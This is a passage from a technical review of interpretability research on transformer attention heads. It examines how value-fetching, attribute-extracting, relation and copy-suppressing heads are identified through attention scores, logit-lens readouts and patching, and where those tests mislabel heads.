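| 18.20 | 43 | 27 | 9 | 23.20 | 24 | 59 | 17 |
| 18.25 | 28 | 13 | 10 | 24.0 | 13 | 28 | 16 |
| 18.28 | 53 | 1 | 5 | 24.5 | 17 | 66 | 18 |
| 19.8 | 36 | 34 | 14 | 24.8 | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| 19.11 | 35 | 29 | 10 | 25.14 | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| 19.20 | 38 | 13 | 13 | 29.7 | 28 | 61 | 9 |

Attention scores, the share of examples on which a head gives the right object the largest weight, range from 2% to 90%, with a median of about 34%. Thirty-four of the forty heads score above the range expected from picking an object at random, but 28 score below 50%.

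Haklay and colleagues marked the ten worst heads on each test. This rule would mark ten heads even if all forty performed perfectly, so the marks matter less than the scores. They marked three heads (21.0, 21.25 and 24.5) on all three tests and 22 heads on none.

Head 24.5 most clearly departs from the results expected of a value-fetching head. Wrong addresses could explain some of its errors, since the model gets about a third of such prompts wrong, but not all of them. The head ranked a wrong object first on 66% of the examples. If the model was wrong on the usual 34%, then on at least 32% of the examples the head favored a wrong object while the model answered correctly.

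Head 21.3, which Prakash and colleagues used to illustrate the whole group, is a better case. It attended most to the right object on 72% of the examples and wrote a wrong object on 26%. These figures add up to almost 100%, as expected of a head that copies whichever object it attends to. Its wrong choices are also few enough that the model's own mistakes could account for them.

The value fetchers that don't show the expected results are mostly late heads. In layers 14 to 19, the 22 value fetchers attend most to the right object on 53% of the examples on average, and put a wrong object first on 12%. For the 18 heads from layer 20 onwards, the averages are 25% and 41%. The ten worst readout scores all come from these later layers. The late heads' outputs decode into the names of objects, but often the wrong ones, so the usual explanation for a failed readout, that the head writes in a code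 the unembedding can't decode, doesn't apply here.

The second and third scores are better for identifying heads that don't fit the role than for confirming value fetchers, because both count failures, and a head that writes nothing gets a perfect zero on each. For example, head 14.13 scored 0% for wrong objects, even though it hardly fits the role, having attended most to the right object on only 2% of the examples. The analysis didn't report how often the right object came first, which would show whether a head writes the value.

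The patching scores are even harder to interpret. They range from 3% to 18%, so each head's patch failed to help the right answer on at least 82% of the examples. This rules out a strong suppressor among the forty heads. But an irrelevant head would score low, and so would an address head, because replacing its output normally hurts the right answer. Telling these apart would require knowing whether the patch moved the model towards the counterfactual's value.

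Haklay and colleagues also ran an experiment with results more favorable to the original label. Swapping the weights of two heads that do the same job should barely change the model's predictions. For every pair of heads in the circuit, they swapped the QK circuits and the OV circuits separately, and used the size of the change in predictions as the distance between the two heads. They then scored each grouping of the heads from −1 to 1, where a positive score means that heads are closer to their own group than to the nearest other one. The published groups scored 0.17, random groups scored −0.24, and the agent's own groups averaged −0.13. The published groups' score is modest, but it suggests that they reflect a real difference in function.

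The results support "value fetcher" as a name for the group and as a fair description of heads such as 21.3, but the name is misleading for heads such as 24.5.

### Whether a label holds on other prompts

These percentages are averages over one kind of prompt. A head that scores 50% could attend to the right object at random half the time, or it could always do so for objects early in the list and never for later ones. In the second case, the head would have a clear role, but only for early objects. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to break the score down by factors such as the right object's position and whether the model answers correctly.

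Small changes in wording can greatly affect patching results. Prakash and colleagues patched the heads that pass on the right object's position, using counterfactual prompts with various changes, and counted how often the model named the object in the matching place. The model named that object on 38% of prompts when the counterfactual had extra words between the object and its box ("the fan is contained in the Box H"), but only 16%, close to chance, when one clause named the box before the object ("Box C contains the disk"). A value fetcher that depends on these heads might therefore look reliable or useless depending on the phrasing.

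Further training can change a head's label too. Prakash and colleagues repeated their search in Goat-7B and in FLoat-7B, which they trained on the same arithmetic data with a different method. In each model, 27 of LLaMA-7B's forty value fetchers were still labelled value fetchers. Five of the forty (14.13, 15.13, 15.18, 18.3 and 18.28) are labelled Position Transmitters in Goat-7B, meaning heads that pass the address to the value fetchers. Four of those five are labelled value fetchers in FLoat-7B. In LLaMA-7B, each of the five put a wrong object first on at most 4% of examples. This low rate could mean they write the right object, but heads that pass on an address would get the same score.

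Labels based on attention patterns are only moderately stable, even within one model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigned roles to heads by their average attention in a task that involves continuing a repeated pattern. The labels agreed across repeated draws for 77% to 87% of heads. Halving or doubling the cutoffs changed 7% to 35% of the labels.

The gap between a narrow task and ordinary text is often wider, as it was for the supposed previous-token head in Pythia-160M. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for browsing what a head does across a broad sample of text. They conclude from their own cases and earlier work that a head's behavior on such a sample rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Their examples come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and the mismatch differs in each example.

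One head was known to help track the width of a line of text, for which it attends from one line break to the previous one. On broader text, it also showed two unrelated behaviors. It attends from the end of a long word to its beginning when the tokenizer has split the word, and from the last three digits of a year to the leading 1. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 this way, but the head attends strongly only up to 1986, a limit that tests on 1776 and 1945 would not reveal.

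Another head's role is closer to value fetching. In multiple-choice questions, it attends to the right option and copies its label. But none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. They included sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers. In the cases Luger and colleagues examined, the head attended to something the model had marked as relevant and copied what was stored there. The researchers think it probably has one general behavior, of which choosing an answer is a special case, but they couldn't describe that behavior precisely enough to test it. LLaMA-7B's value fetchers might be similar. Because their scores come from the box task, the scores can't show whether these heads specialize in looking up objects or copy relevant words of any kind.

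A third head attends to the item that doesn't belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say that all of them are in one country, although one isn't. The head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others 98% of the time. But when they went back to ordinary text, many examples didn't clearly fit this pattern. In one, about a trip to Zambia, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention on "a" fell to 0.08.

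## How the tests change when the fact is stored in the weights

The right next word after "The Colosseum is in the country of" is "Italy", which the prompt doesn't contain. There is no value token, so no head can fetch the answer the way a value-fetching head fetches "apple". The model has to get from "Colosseum" to "Italy" using its weights, and the three tests need new targets. (A prompt can also state something that conflicts with a stored fact, which gives the model two sources for its answer.)

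Researchers who study stored facts divide such a prompt into a subject (the Colosseum), a relation (being in a country) and an attribute (Italy, the answer). The closest counterpart to a value-fetching head is an attribute-extracting head, which attends to the subject and writes the attribute into the final position.

### Enrichment, then extraction

The standard account comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

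The first experiment blocked the final position's attention to chosen tokens, a few neighboring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. So the final position seems to receive information about the relation first and about the subject later.

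By that stage, the vector at the subject's last token contains information related to the subject as well as its name. When the researchers applied the unembedding to this vector for "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". They compared the top 50 words for each subject with words from Wikipedia passages about it, and nearly half matched in the upper layers. Removing the output of ten consecutive early MLPs at that position cut the share of matches by about 88%, while removing the output of the attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

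Geva and colleagues call this process subject enrichment. The early MLPs add many facts about the Colosseum to its vector, and later heads extract the one that completes the prompt. The relation comes after the subject in the Colosseum prompt, so the model enriches "Colosseum" without any information about which fact will be needed.

### The three tests restated

For top-attention accuracy, the expected token becomes the last token of the subject, which is the only subject position that can receive information from the whole name. The score is otherwise computed the same way, but it is weaker evidence than in the box task. In the box task, the head had to attend to the right object among several, whereas a prompt about a stored fact usually has one subject, so a head that attends to any name would score 100%. Adding a second landmark, as in "Unlike the Louvre, the Colosseum is in the country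 of", tests whether the head attends to the right one. Some prompts also begin with the subject, which can then act as an attention sink. A short prefix such as "Fact:" avoids this.

For the logit-lens readout, the expected word is "Italy". A head that only copies the word it attends to would write "Colosseum", so a top rank for "Italy" shows that the model has converted the subject into the attribute, in this head or before it. The comparison words should include other countries, such as "France", and other facts about the subject, such as "Rome". The head isn't using the subject if "France" scores as high as "Italy", and it isn't selecting the attribute that fits the relation if "Rome" scores that high.

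For counterfactual patching, the second prompt changes the subject. The right answer to "The Louvre is in the country of" is "France", so patching an attribute-extracting head from this prompt into the original should make "Italy" less likely and "France" more likely.

A rise in "France" is less specific evidence of what the head wrote than a rise in "hat" was in the box task. The head might have written "France", or it might have written "Louvre", which a later MLP converted into "France" using its weights.

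### Attributes in a head's weights

Geva and colleagues tested the extraction step by applying the unembedding to the combined output of all the heads in a layer at the final position. They counted an extraction event if the top word was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, 68.2% of prompts had an extraction event in at least one layer. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this to 30.2%. When they applied the same readout to the MLPs, the top word was the answer in 31.3% of prompts.

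An extraction event depends on all the heads in a layer, so it doesn't identify any one of them. To find individual heads, the researchers looked at the weights. They multiplied each subject token's embedding (its vector before any layer has processed it) by a head's OV matrix and used the result to rank the vocabulary. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head that put the attribute in the top ten. In GPT-2, these subject-to-attribute mappings came from 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the heads that appeared most often each encoded hundreds of mappings.

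Geva and colleagues conclude that attention heads store some facts, contrary to the common view that MLPs store them. Their percentages for such facts could be too low, because they tested the heads' weights on the subject's bare embedding, while in a normal run the head receives the enriched vector. But finding a suitable mapping in the weights doesn't show that the head attended to the subject on a given prompt, so this test can't replace the attention test.

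It is also hard to tell whether a head converts the subject into the attribute or copies an attribute already in the subject's vector. At the extraction events, the attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in a readout of that vector, which suggests the heads do more than copy the top-ranked word. But the attribute may still already be in the vector, since 1,000th out of 50,000 is in the top 2% and a head can read an attribute from directions that the unembedding doesn't use.

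A case from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind suggests copying. The team asked Pythia-2.8B which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. All of them play baseball, basketball or American football, and the team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

Head 16.20 shows almost exactly the expected pattern. When the team patched in activations from athletes in other sports, this head had the largest direct effect on the answer. It attended mostly to the last token of the athlete's name. To test what the head outputs, the team multiplied the vector at that token by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding, then used the result to rank the three sports. The correct sport ranked first for 98% of athletes, compared with about a third expected by chance.

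But the same matrices could already extract the sport from the vector at layer 6 with about 90% accuracy. They were only slightly less accurate when the prompt was just the athlete's name. Early MLPs therefore seem to look up the sport, and head 16.20 copies it ten layers later, which means a head can pass all three tests without storing the fact.

The case also shows that the tests can underrate a head. For some athletes, head 16.20 attends to an earlier part of the name, possibly because the model has identified the person before the name ends. A rule that accepts only the last name token would count these as misses. The head also writes the sport at the last name token, where the next five most important heads pick up much of what they carry to the final position. Patching head 16.20 only at the final position would not affect this second route.

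### Heads that use only the relation

A head can promote the right attribute without using the subject. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found such heads in Pythia-2.8B, using 106 prompts covering ten relations. On a prompt asking for the Colosseum's country, the model ranked "Italy" first, followed by "Albania", which fits only the relation, and "Rome", which fits only the subject.

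To trace these two influences, Chughtai and colleagues split each head's direct logit attribution for the right answer by source token, and summed the contributions from the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens separately. They then averaged over prompts with the same relation. They called a head a subject head if the subject contributed more than ten times as much as the relation, a relation head if the relation contributed more than ten times as much as the subject, and a mixed head otherwise. For example, a head that gets 3.0 from the subject and 0.2 from the relation is a subject head, but one that gets 3.0 and 0.5 is mixed. They say the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

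A relation head attends to words such as "country" and raises the logits of many countries, including "Italy", the right answer on this prompt. MLPs at the final position do much the same. The table uses invented numbers to show how these contributions can add up to the order the model gave.

| Component | Added to "Italy" | Added to "Albania" | Added to "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 3 | 0 | 3 |
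| Relation head | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| MLPs | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7** | **4** | **3** |

No component in the table puts "Italy" ahead of both alternatives, but the sum of the components does. Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern additive. A head can therefore contribute to the right answer even though its own readout doesn't single out that answer.

A researcher could easily mistake the relation head for an attribute-extracting head. Its direct logit attribution for "Italy" is positive, and "Italy" might rank near the top of its readout on this one prompt. Setting its output to zero would lower the logit for "Italy" by 2, which looks like causal evidence that the head carries the fact.

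Patching from the Louvre prompt reveals a relation head. Both prompts ask for a country, so the head's output is nearly the same in both runs, and the patch hardly changes the scores for "Italy" or "France". When Chughtai and colleagues patched the top few relation heads, the model's performance didn't fall on average. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject, so the test is worth repeating in each model.

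A head that attends to the relation may not be using the subject, but its attention pattern alone can't show this. Mixed heads often favor the right attribute even in the part of their output that comes from the relation's tokens, because earlier layers have moved information about the subject there. A head could therefore attend only to "country" and still use information about the Colosseum.

Subject heads have the opposite limitation. They can write a fact about the subject that the prompt didn't ask for, as when Chughtai and colleagues found one that still wrote "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". This happens partly because the vector at the subject is the same whatever the prompt goes on to ask. Apart from the scale set by the final normalisation, the relation can change only how much attention the head gives that vector.

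If full attention to "Colosseum" would add 4 to the logit for "Italy" and 3 to the logit for "Europe", an attention weight of 0.5 would add 2 and 1.5, and no weight would put "Europe" ahead. The relation can determine the answer only if it changes which heads attend to the subject, or if other components raise the logits of words that fit the relation. In Geva and colleagues' account, the final position uses the relation to query the subject, but one head reading from one position can't select the right attribute alone.

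The choice of subjects also affects the results. In Pythia-2.8B, Chughtai and colleagues found that head 22.17 extracts "basketball" but not other sports, while the Google DeepMind team found that it mattered for basketball players and some baseball players. Depending on the athletes tested, the head could look like a reliable sport extractor or irrelevant, so it helps to report the scores for each attribute separately. A head may also do other things on ordinary text. Luger and colleagues cite one that researchers first identified as predicting the next item in a sequence, but that also copied words, made comparisons and produced acronyms on more general text.

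### Heads that pass the subject on

Some heads move the subject to the final position, where later MLPs convert it into the answer. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied this in GPT-2 small with 225 prompts whose answer is a country's capital. Path patching pointed to two heads, 9.8 and 10.0 (L9H8 and L10H0 in the paper).

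Heads 9.8 and 10.0 both attend mainly to the country. Lv and colleagues measured the correlation between that attention and how strongly each head wrote the country's name, much as Wang and colleagues had done for the name movers. The correlation was 0.77 for head 9.8 and 0.90 for head 10.0. On a prompt about France, both heads therefore write "France", although the right answer is "Paris".

Head 9.8 also does part of the conversion from country to capital. When the researchers multiplied the vector at the country's name by the head's OV matrix and applied the unembedding, correct capitals appeared among the top five words. Some appeared even when they used the country's embedding alone. Head 10.0 has no such mapping in its weights. It is active in many tasks, including some that need only information from the prompt, and seems to amplify head 9.8's output.

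The MLP in layer 10 completes the step from country to capital. In a readout of the residual stream, the country scored higher than the capital until just before this MLP and lower just after it. Yet a readout of the MLP's own output gave both words a probability of about zero. The output was nearly at right angles to both words' unembedding vectors, but it could still change which of two words with similar scores ranked higher.

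To find the part responsible, Lv and colleagues approximated the MLP's output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant vector. They projected the constant vector onto the plane containing the unembedding vectors of the country and the capital. Within that plane, its direction was close to the direction from the country to the capital (cosine similarity 0.946). The projection ignores everything outside the plane, so it shows the direction of the push but not its size. Because the logit lens missed this contribution, they warn against relying on it alone to interpret the output of a head or an MLP.

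GPT-2 small does poorly at this task, giving the right capital an average probability of 5.53% and tending to continue with safe words such as "not". Lv and colleagues report similar mechanisms in larger models, including the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2.

A second counterfactual helps distinguish the kinds of head in these studies. It keeps the subject and changes the relation, as in "The Colosseum is in the continent of", where the answer is "Europe". The table gives the expected results when the original prompt asks for the country.

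| Kind of head | Attends most to | Top of readout | Patch from the Louvre prompt | Patch from the continent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head that writes countries | Colosseum | Italy | Italy falls, France rises | little change |
| Relation head | country | many countries | little change | countries fall, continents rise |
| Mixed head | either | Italy, then other countries | Italy falls, France rises | countries fall, continents rise |
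| Head that passes the subject on | Colosseum | Colosseum | Italy falls, France rises | little change |

The predictions of "little change" for the continent prompt assume that the relation doesn't affect how much the head attends to the subject, but sometimes it does.

Only the logit-lens readout distinguishes the first kind of head from the last, because both attend to the subject and patching either one changes the answer to match the patched-in subject. Path patching to the logits doesn't distinguish them either if it lets the MLPs recompute, because a later MLP can turn "Louvre" into "France".

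### When a question has several answers

*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) found much the same split between attention and MLPs in newer models, using questions with several right answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct were asked to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. In the middle layers, attention mainly raised the logit of the subject itself and raised the answers' logits only slightly. The MLPs strongly raised the logits of all three answers, including any the model had already given. From about layer 28, attention lowered the logits of the answers already given, and the MLPs strengthened this effect.

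The expected results change as the list grows, so each step of the answer needs its own scores. After "List three cities from China: 1. Beijing 2.", the prompt already contains one correct city, which the model shouldn't repeat. A late head that attends to "Beijing" and lowers its logit is useful here, but it would fail a test that expects attention to "China" and a new city at the top of the readout.

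Yan and Jia split the readout by source token, as Chughtai and colleagues did, but summed over all the heads in a layer, so a few heads that raise the answers' logits could be hidden by others that lower them. The result also varied by relation, with attention raising the answers' logits more clearly for cities than for songs or films. They kept only lists with three correct answers, which were about 70% of the city lists but at most 15% of the song and film lists.

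### Several paths to one fact

More recent work suggests that even subject enrichment has no single location. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the layers that must process "Angela Merkel" before Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

The first step was to find the earliest layer after which the vectors for the subject, Merkel, needed no more processing. This meant freezing those vectors at one layer, using them in every later layer and checking whether the answer was still "German". The second step was to try skipping layers before that point. The skipped layers received activations from the same prompt with Bill Gates as the subject, for which the right answer is "English", so they couldn't supply the fact about Merkel.

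In the paper's illustration, jumping from the embedding to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserves "German". The next jump goes from layer 4 to layer 8. The search continues until it finds a set of layers that is enough to produce the right answer and from which no layer can be removed without losing that answer.

For most facts, this set included more than one layer and skipped some layers in between. When the researchers extended the search past the point where the model normally finishes, they usually found at least one other set that worked, often deeper and longer than the first. These alternatives come from runs with altered activations, so they show what the model can do, which may differ from what it normally does.

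A head's input is harder to trace when the fact is stored in the weights, because more than one layer can supply the same attribute. If a researcher disables one early MLP at "Merkel" and a later head still writes "German", the head may still depend on the enriched subject representation.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic reported similar redundancy in individual neurons. Many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so the researchers describe recall as running through several interpretable paths. They were testing the objection that facts are too spread out to understand neuron by neuron, and they conclude that a distributed fact can still be understood.

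This evidence is about MLP neurons. If the answer "Italy" also reaches the output through several heads, a researcher may have to patch those heads together to change it to "France", as with LLaMA-7B's value fetchers.

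## When attention and readout disagree

Top-attention accuracy and the logit-lens readout should agree on a value-fetching head, but they can disagree on other heads. A head can attend to the value but lower its logit, attend to one word but write another, or write the value after reading it from a position where an earlier head left a copy. In each case, we would mislabel the head if we relied on its attention score alone.

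### Heads that write against the value

Some prompts state a false fact and then repeat the sentence without its last word, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from its weights. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small 10,000 of these prompts, and it ranked the false answer above the true one on 96% of them.

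They then compared how much each head directly added to the logits of the two answers. Several heads, including the name mover 9.9, added more to the logit for "Google" than to the logit for the other answer. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 had a strong effect in the opposite direction, and together they made up about 70% of the attention heads' total contribution against "Google". These are the two name-suppressing heads that Wang and colleagues had found in the name-completion task.

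Both heads attend mainly to "Google" but lower its logit, by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head in the model. They don't promote "Apple" either, since they add less to its logit than the average for their layers. They help the true answer only by suppressing the false one. Someone looking only at attention would mistake each head for a value fetcher, because it attends to the word that the prompt gives as the answer.

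Changing the heads confirmed the direction of their effect. When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they instead multiplied the heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share rose to about 50%. They did this after the softmax, so the other attention weights stayed the same and that position contributed five times as much to each head's output. If the heads had been value fetchers, this would have made "Google" more likely.

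### Copy suppression

It seems odd for a head to attend to a word only to lower its logit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain how this happens in head 10.7, using the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should end in "war":

1. Earlier components predict "love", because the word is already in the text.
2. That prediction shapes the head's query at "and", so the head attends back to "love".
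3. The head's OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", which helps "war".

The head's attention therefore results from the model's prediction. On the iPhone prompt, head 10.7 presumably attends to "Google" because other heads have already made "Google" likely.

Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. To test the QK circuit, the researchers built a query from the unembedding vector of each word in the vocabulary, as if the model were predicting that word, and compared it with the keys for every word. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best match was the word's own key. The match was weaker when they built the query from the word's input representation. This suggests that the head responds to predictions and does not simply match any word to itself, which was a possible explanation because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed words.

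To test the OV circuit, they calculated what the head would write if it attended to only one word. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, that word was among the ten whose logits fell the most. On web text, when the head attended strongly to a word, that word was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

In the last step, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression. For each source position, they kept only the part of the output that lowered the model's prediction of the word at that position, and only for the 5% of source words that the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced the rest with an average. What remained reproduced 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. This is unusually strong support for a head's label because it covers ordinary text instead of one task. Still, almost a quarter of the effect is unexplained,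 and the researchers can't say exactly when the head will suppress a word or by how much.

### False answers, or any copied answer

The iPhone result doesn't show whether the heads suppress only false statements or whatever the model is about to copy. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, one of two replications from 2025, showed that they suppress copying in general. It used a true opening statement: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppressed only false statements, increasing their attention should not have reduced the share of true answers. But GPT-2 small's share fell below 90% with five times the normal attention, and below 70% with ten times. Pythia-6.9B's share also fell below 70% with ten times the attention on its own suppressing heads, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

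Suppressing one copied word largely let the model copy another from the subject's name, so the rise to 50% does not necessarily show better recall. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contains the true answer. With ten times the attention, the model gave the true answer on 71% of those prompts but on only 23% of the others. On 45% of the others, it gave neither answer.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in the second replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, by sorting the prompts by topic. They found that increasing the heads' attention made true answers outnumber false ones in only three categories: vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. In the first two, almost every prompt asks which company makes a product, and the product's name usually contains the company's, as in "Nintendo DS Lite".

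Dotsinski and colleagues also found a fault in the original data, which was supposed to contain only facts that the model knew. Without the false statement, GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first on just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. The main result held when they kept only suitable prompts. Among prompts where the model gave one of the two answers, multiplying the attention by five raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

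The effect also depended on wording. The same change raised the share of true answers to 50% with "Validate" in place of "Redefine", but only to 31% with "Review". Replacing the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:") brought true answers to about half without any change to the heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found no pair of heads with a comparable effect. Disabling the head that most favored the false answer, or increasing the attention of two that favored the true one, raised true answers from 15% to at most 22%.

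The answer a head favors can even depend on the topic. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* describes head 5 of layer 24 in Pythia-6.9B, which favors the false answer when the answer is a place and the true one when it is a language. Its lead for the false answer averages only 0.03 over all prompts, but the standard deviation is 0.78. A researcher who looked only at the average readout would conclude that this head has no part in the task.

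Why models develop suppressing heads is less clear. One idea, from McDougall and colleagues, is that early heads learn to copy words too freely and later heads learn to correct them. The training history of Pythia models fits this idea. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tracked performance on the name-completion task, where the model should avoid the name that appears twice. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia-160M ranked the right name above the repeated one on only 31.7% of prompts, below the 50% expected by chance. This was partly because a group of heads copied the repeated name.

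At that point, the head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model gave that name less than 1% of its attention and barely affected the name's logit. Both the attention and the suppression grew together as the model recovered, after the copying had developed. When Dahiya and Blondin put the finished head's parameters into the early model, they got 35% to 68% of the total improvement in the right name's lead, depending on the model's size.

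### Heads that attend to one word and write another

Unlike suppressing heads, some heads act on a different word from the one they attend to. This matters most when a question doesn't repeat the wording of the text. Suppose a long document mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question is which character has been to Paris. The answer is "Yuki", but "Eiffel Tower" connects the sentence to the question, so a head could attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki".

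Such a head gets no credit under Wu and colleagues' retrieval score, which requires the word with the most attention to be the word the model produces next. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, the top head's score was 0.97 on ordinary needle tests but 0.03 on NoLiMa, a benchmark of indirect questions like the one about Yuki.

The paper's own method, LOCOS, scores a head by how much it writes towards the answer from the relevant passage, compared with the rest of the text. Let $\phi_j$ be the amount that position $j$ adds, through this head, to the score of the correct answer token. If the passage (the needle) has $m$ tokens and the head can read from $N$ tokens in all, the score for one step of the answer is

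$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{m}{N-m} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j .$$

The final score is the average over all steps where the model produces a correct answer token. The fraction scales the contribution of the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. In the paper's made-up example, a 12-token needle adds 4.7 to "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3, or about 0.23 per 12 tokens. The head therefore scores 4.7 minus 0.23, or about 4.5. A head that raised "Yuki" equally from every position would score zero. Like the plain readout, LOCOS measures only the head's direct effect on the output.

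The method can reverse a ranking based on attention, as it does for two more invented heads that read from "Eiffel Tower". Head A has an attention weight of 0.30 but writes almost nothing towards "Yuki", while head B has a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3. Attention alone would pick head A as the retrieval head. If both heads gave "Eiffel Tower" their largest weight, the strict version of top-attention accuracy, with "Yuki" as the target, would count both as misses and so wouldn't help to choose between them.

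The paper attributes head B's result to its OV circuit, which turns what the head reads into the answer. This explains a head that reads "Paris" and writes "France", since weights can store a permanent link between the two. It can't fully explain the Yuki case, because only this document connects Yuki to the tower. The vector at "Eiffel Tower" must already contain something about Yuki, which an earlier head brought there.

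### What disabling the heads showed

The researchers tested the rankings by disabling the top heads in six models. They replaced each head's query with a fixed average, so the head could no longer direct its attention based on the question. They then used ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure the overlap between each model's answers and the correct ones. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B with 50 heads disabled.

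| How the researchers ranked the heads | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| Wu and colleagues' score, measured on indirect questions | 0.337 |
| Wu and colleagues' score, measured on ordinary needle tests | 0.292 |
| Attention to the needle compared with the rest of the text | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads never took the score below 0.358. The fourth row is a control that uses the LOCOS formula with the attention weight in place of $\phi_j$, so it ignores what the head writes. This ranking closes about half the gap between the best version of Wu and colleagues' score and LOCOS. Much of LOCOS's advantage on this model therefore seems to come from using attention better, and the rest from measuring what the head writes.

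The size of that second part depends on the model. In Qwen3-32B, disabling the top 50 heads left a score of 0.077 with LOCOS and 0.346 with the attention-only version. In Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, the two did about equally well. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only ranking did better, leaving a score of 0.118 with 20 heads disabled, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Reading the heads through a tuned lens closed much of that gap when the researchers disabled many heads, but made the choice of the first few worse. They have no clear explanation for the Gemma result. Measuring what heads write made the ranking more dependable across models, though it didn't improve every result.

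The test could be called circular, because LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so disabling them is bound to lower it. To address this, the researchers disabled the 50 heads with the lowest scores, which they describe as writing towards the answer mainly from outside the needle, and performance hardly changed. But the formula also gives a negative score to a head that attends to the needle and lowers the answer's logit. Some of the lowest-scoring heads could therefore be suppressors, and disabling those wouldn't be expected to hurt performance. The comparisons with random heads and the attention-only ranking are therefore better evidence than this control.

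Disabling the top LOCOS heads also damaged ordinary needle retrieval in five of the six models, though less severely, so these heads aren't used only for indirect questions. Each head may not be important by itself, since patching heads one at a time identifies a largely different set.

Models that handle images show a similar split between attention and output. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, gave four such models several pictures and a question about one of the pictures. They ranked heads by how often each head attended most to the right picture. They also trained a small network on each head's output to pick the right picture from 1,200 candidates, and ranked heads by how often the network succeeded. Between 35 and 47 heads appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

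That overlap is well above chance, because two random lists of 100 from a model with 1,152 heads would share about nine. Still, more than half of the heads that best located the picture were missing from the list of heads whose outputs best identified it. Park and colleagues found that disabling the heads on both lists had the most consistent effect on the models' answers. Disabling heads on only one list often had little more effect than disabling random heads. Using a trained network to read a head's output is a looser test of what the head writes than the logit lens, because the network can find information in any form.

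### Heads that read the value from a relay token

A relay token is a position that holds information from an earlier token for later heads to read. In the box prompt, the comma after "Box C" could be a relay token that holds a copy of "apple". A later head that always reads this copy has a top-attention accuracy of 0% and a perfect readout. It fits the definition of a value-fetching head because the comma holds the answer, but a researcher who looked only at its attention would call it a punctuation head or dismiss it as a head with nothing to read. The head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended to the word "a" in a passage about Zambia was reading this kind of copy.

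*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* also used patching to find the positions that supply the answer in prompts like the one about Pepper the dog. The researcher ran the same prompt with "Rocky" as the name, then replaced the residual stream at one position with its value from the "Pepper" run. Replacing it at the name's own position changed the answer fully to "Pepper" (a recovery of 1.00) at all but the late layers. Replacing it at "dog" in the question had no effect at any layer. So the model doesn't store a copy of the name at "dog", where one might expect a later head to read it.

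The researcher measured the 59% loss by blocking the final position's attention to "Pepper" only in layers 23 to 27, the last of the five-layer windows tested. The paper attributes the other 41% of the prompt's benefit to relay tokens, but the researcher didn't observe any. The final position could have read "Pepper" directly before layer 23, where its attention wasn't blocked. Blocking this attention in every layer at once would settle the question, because any remaining benefit would have to come through another position.

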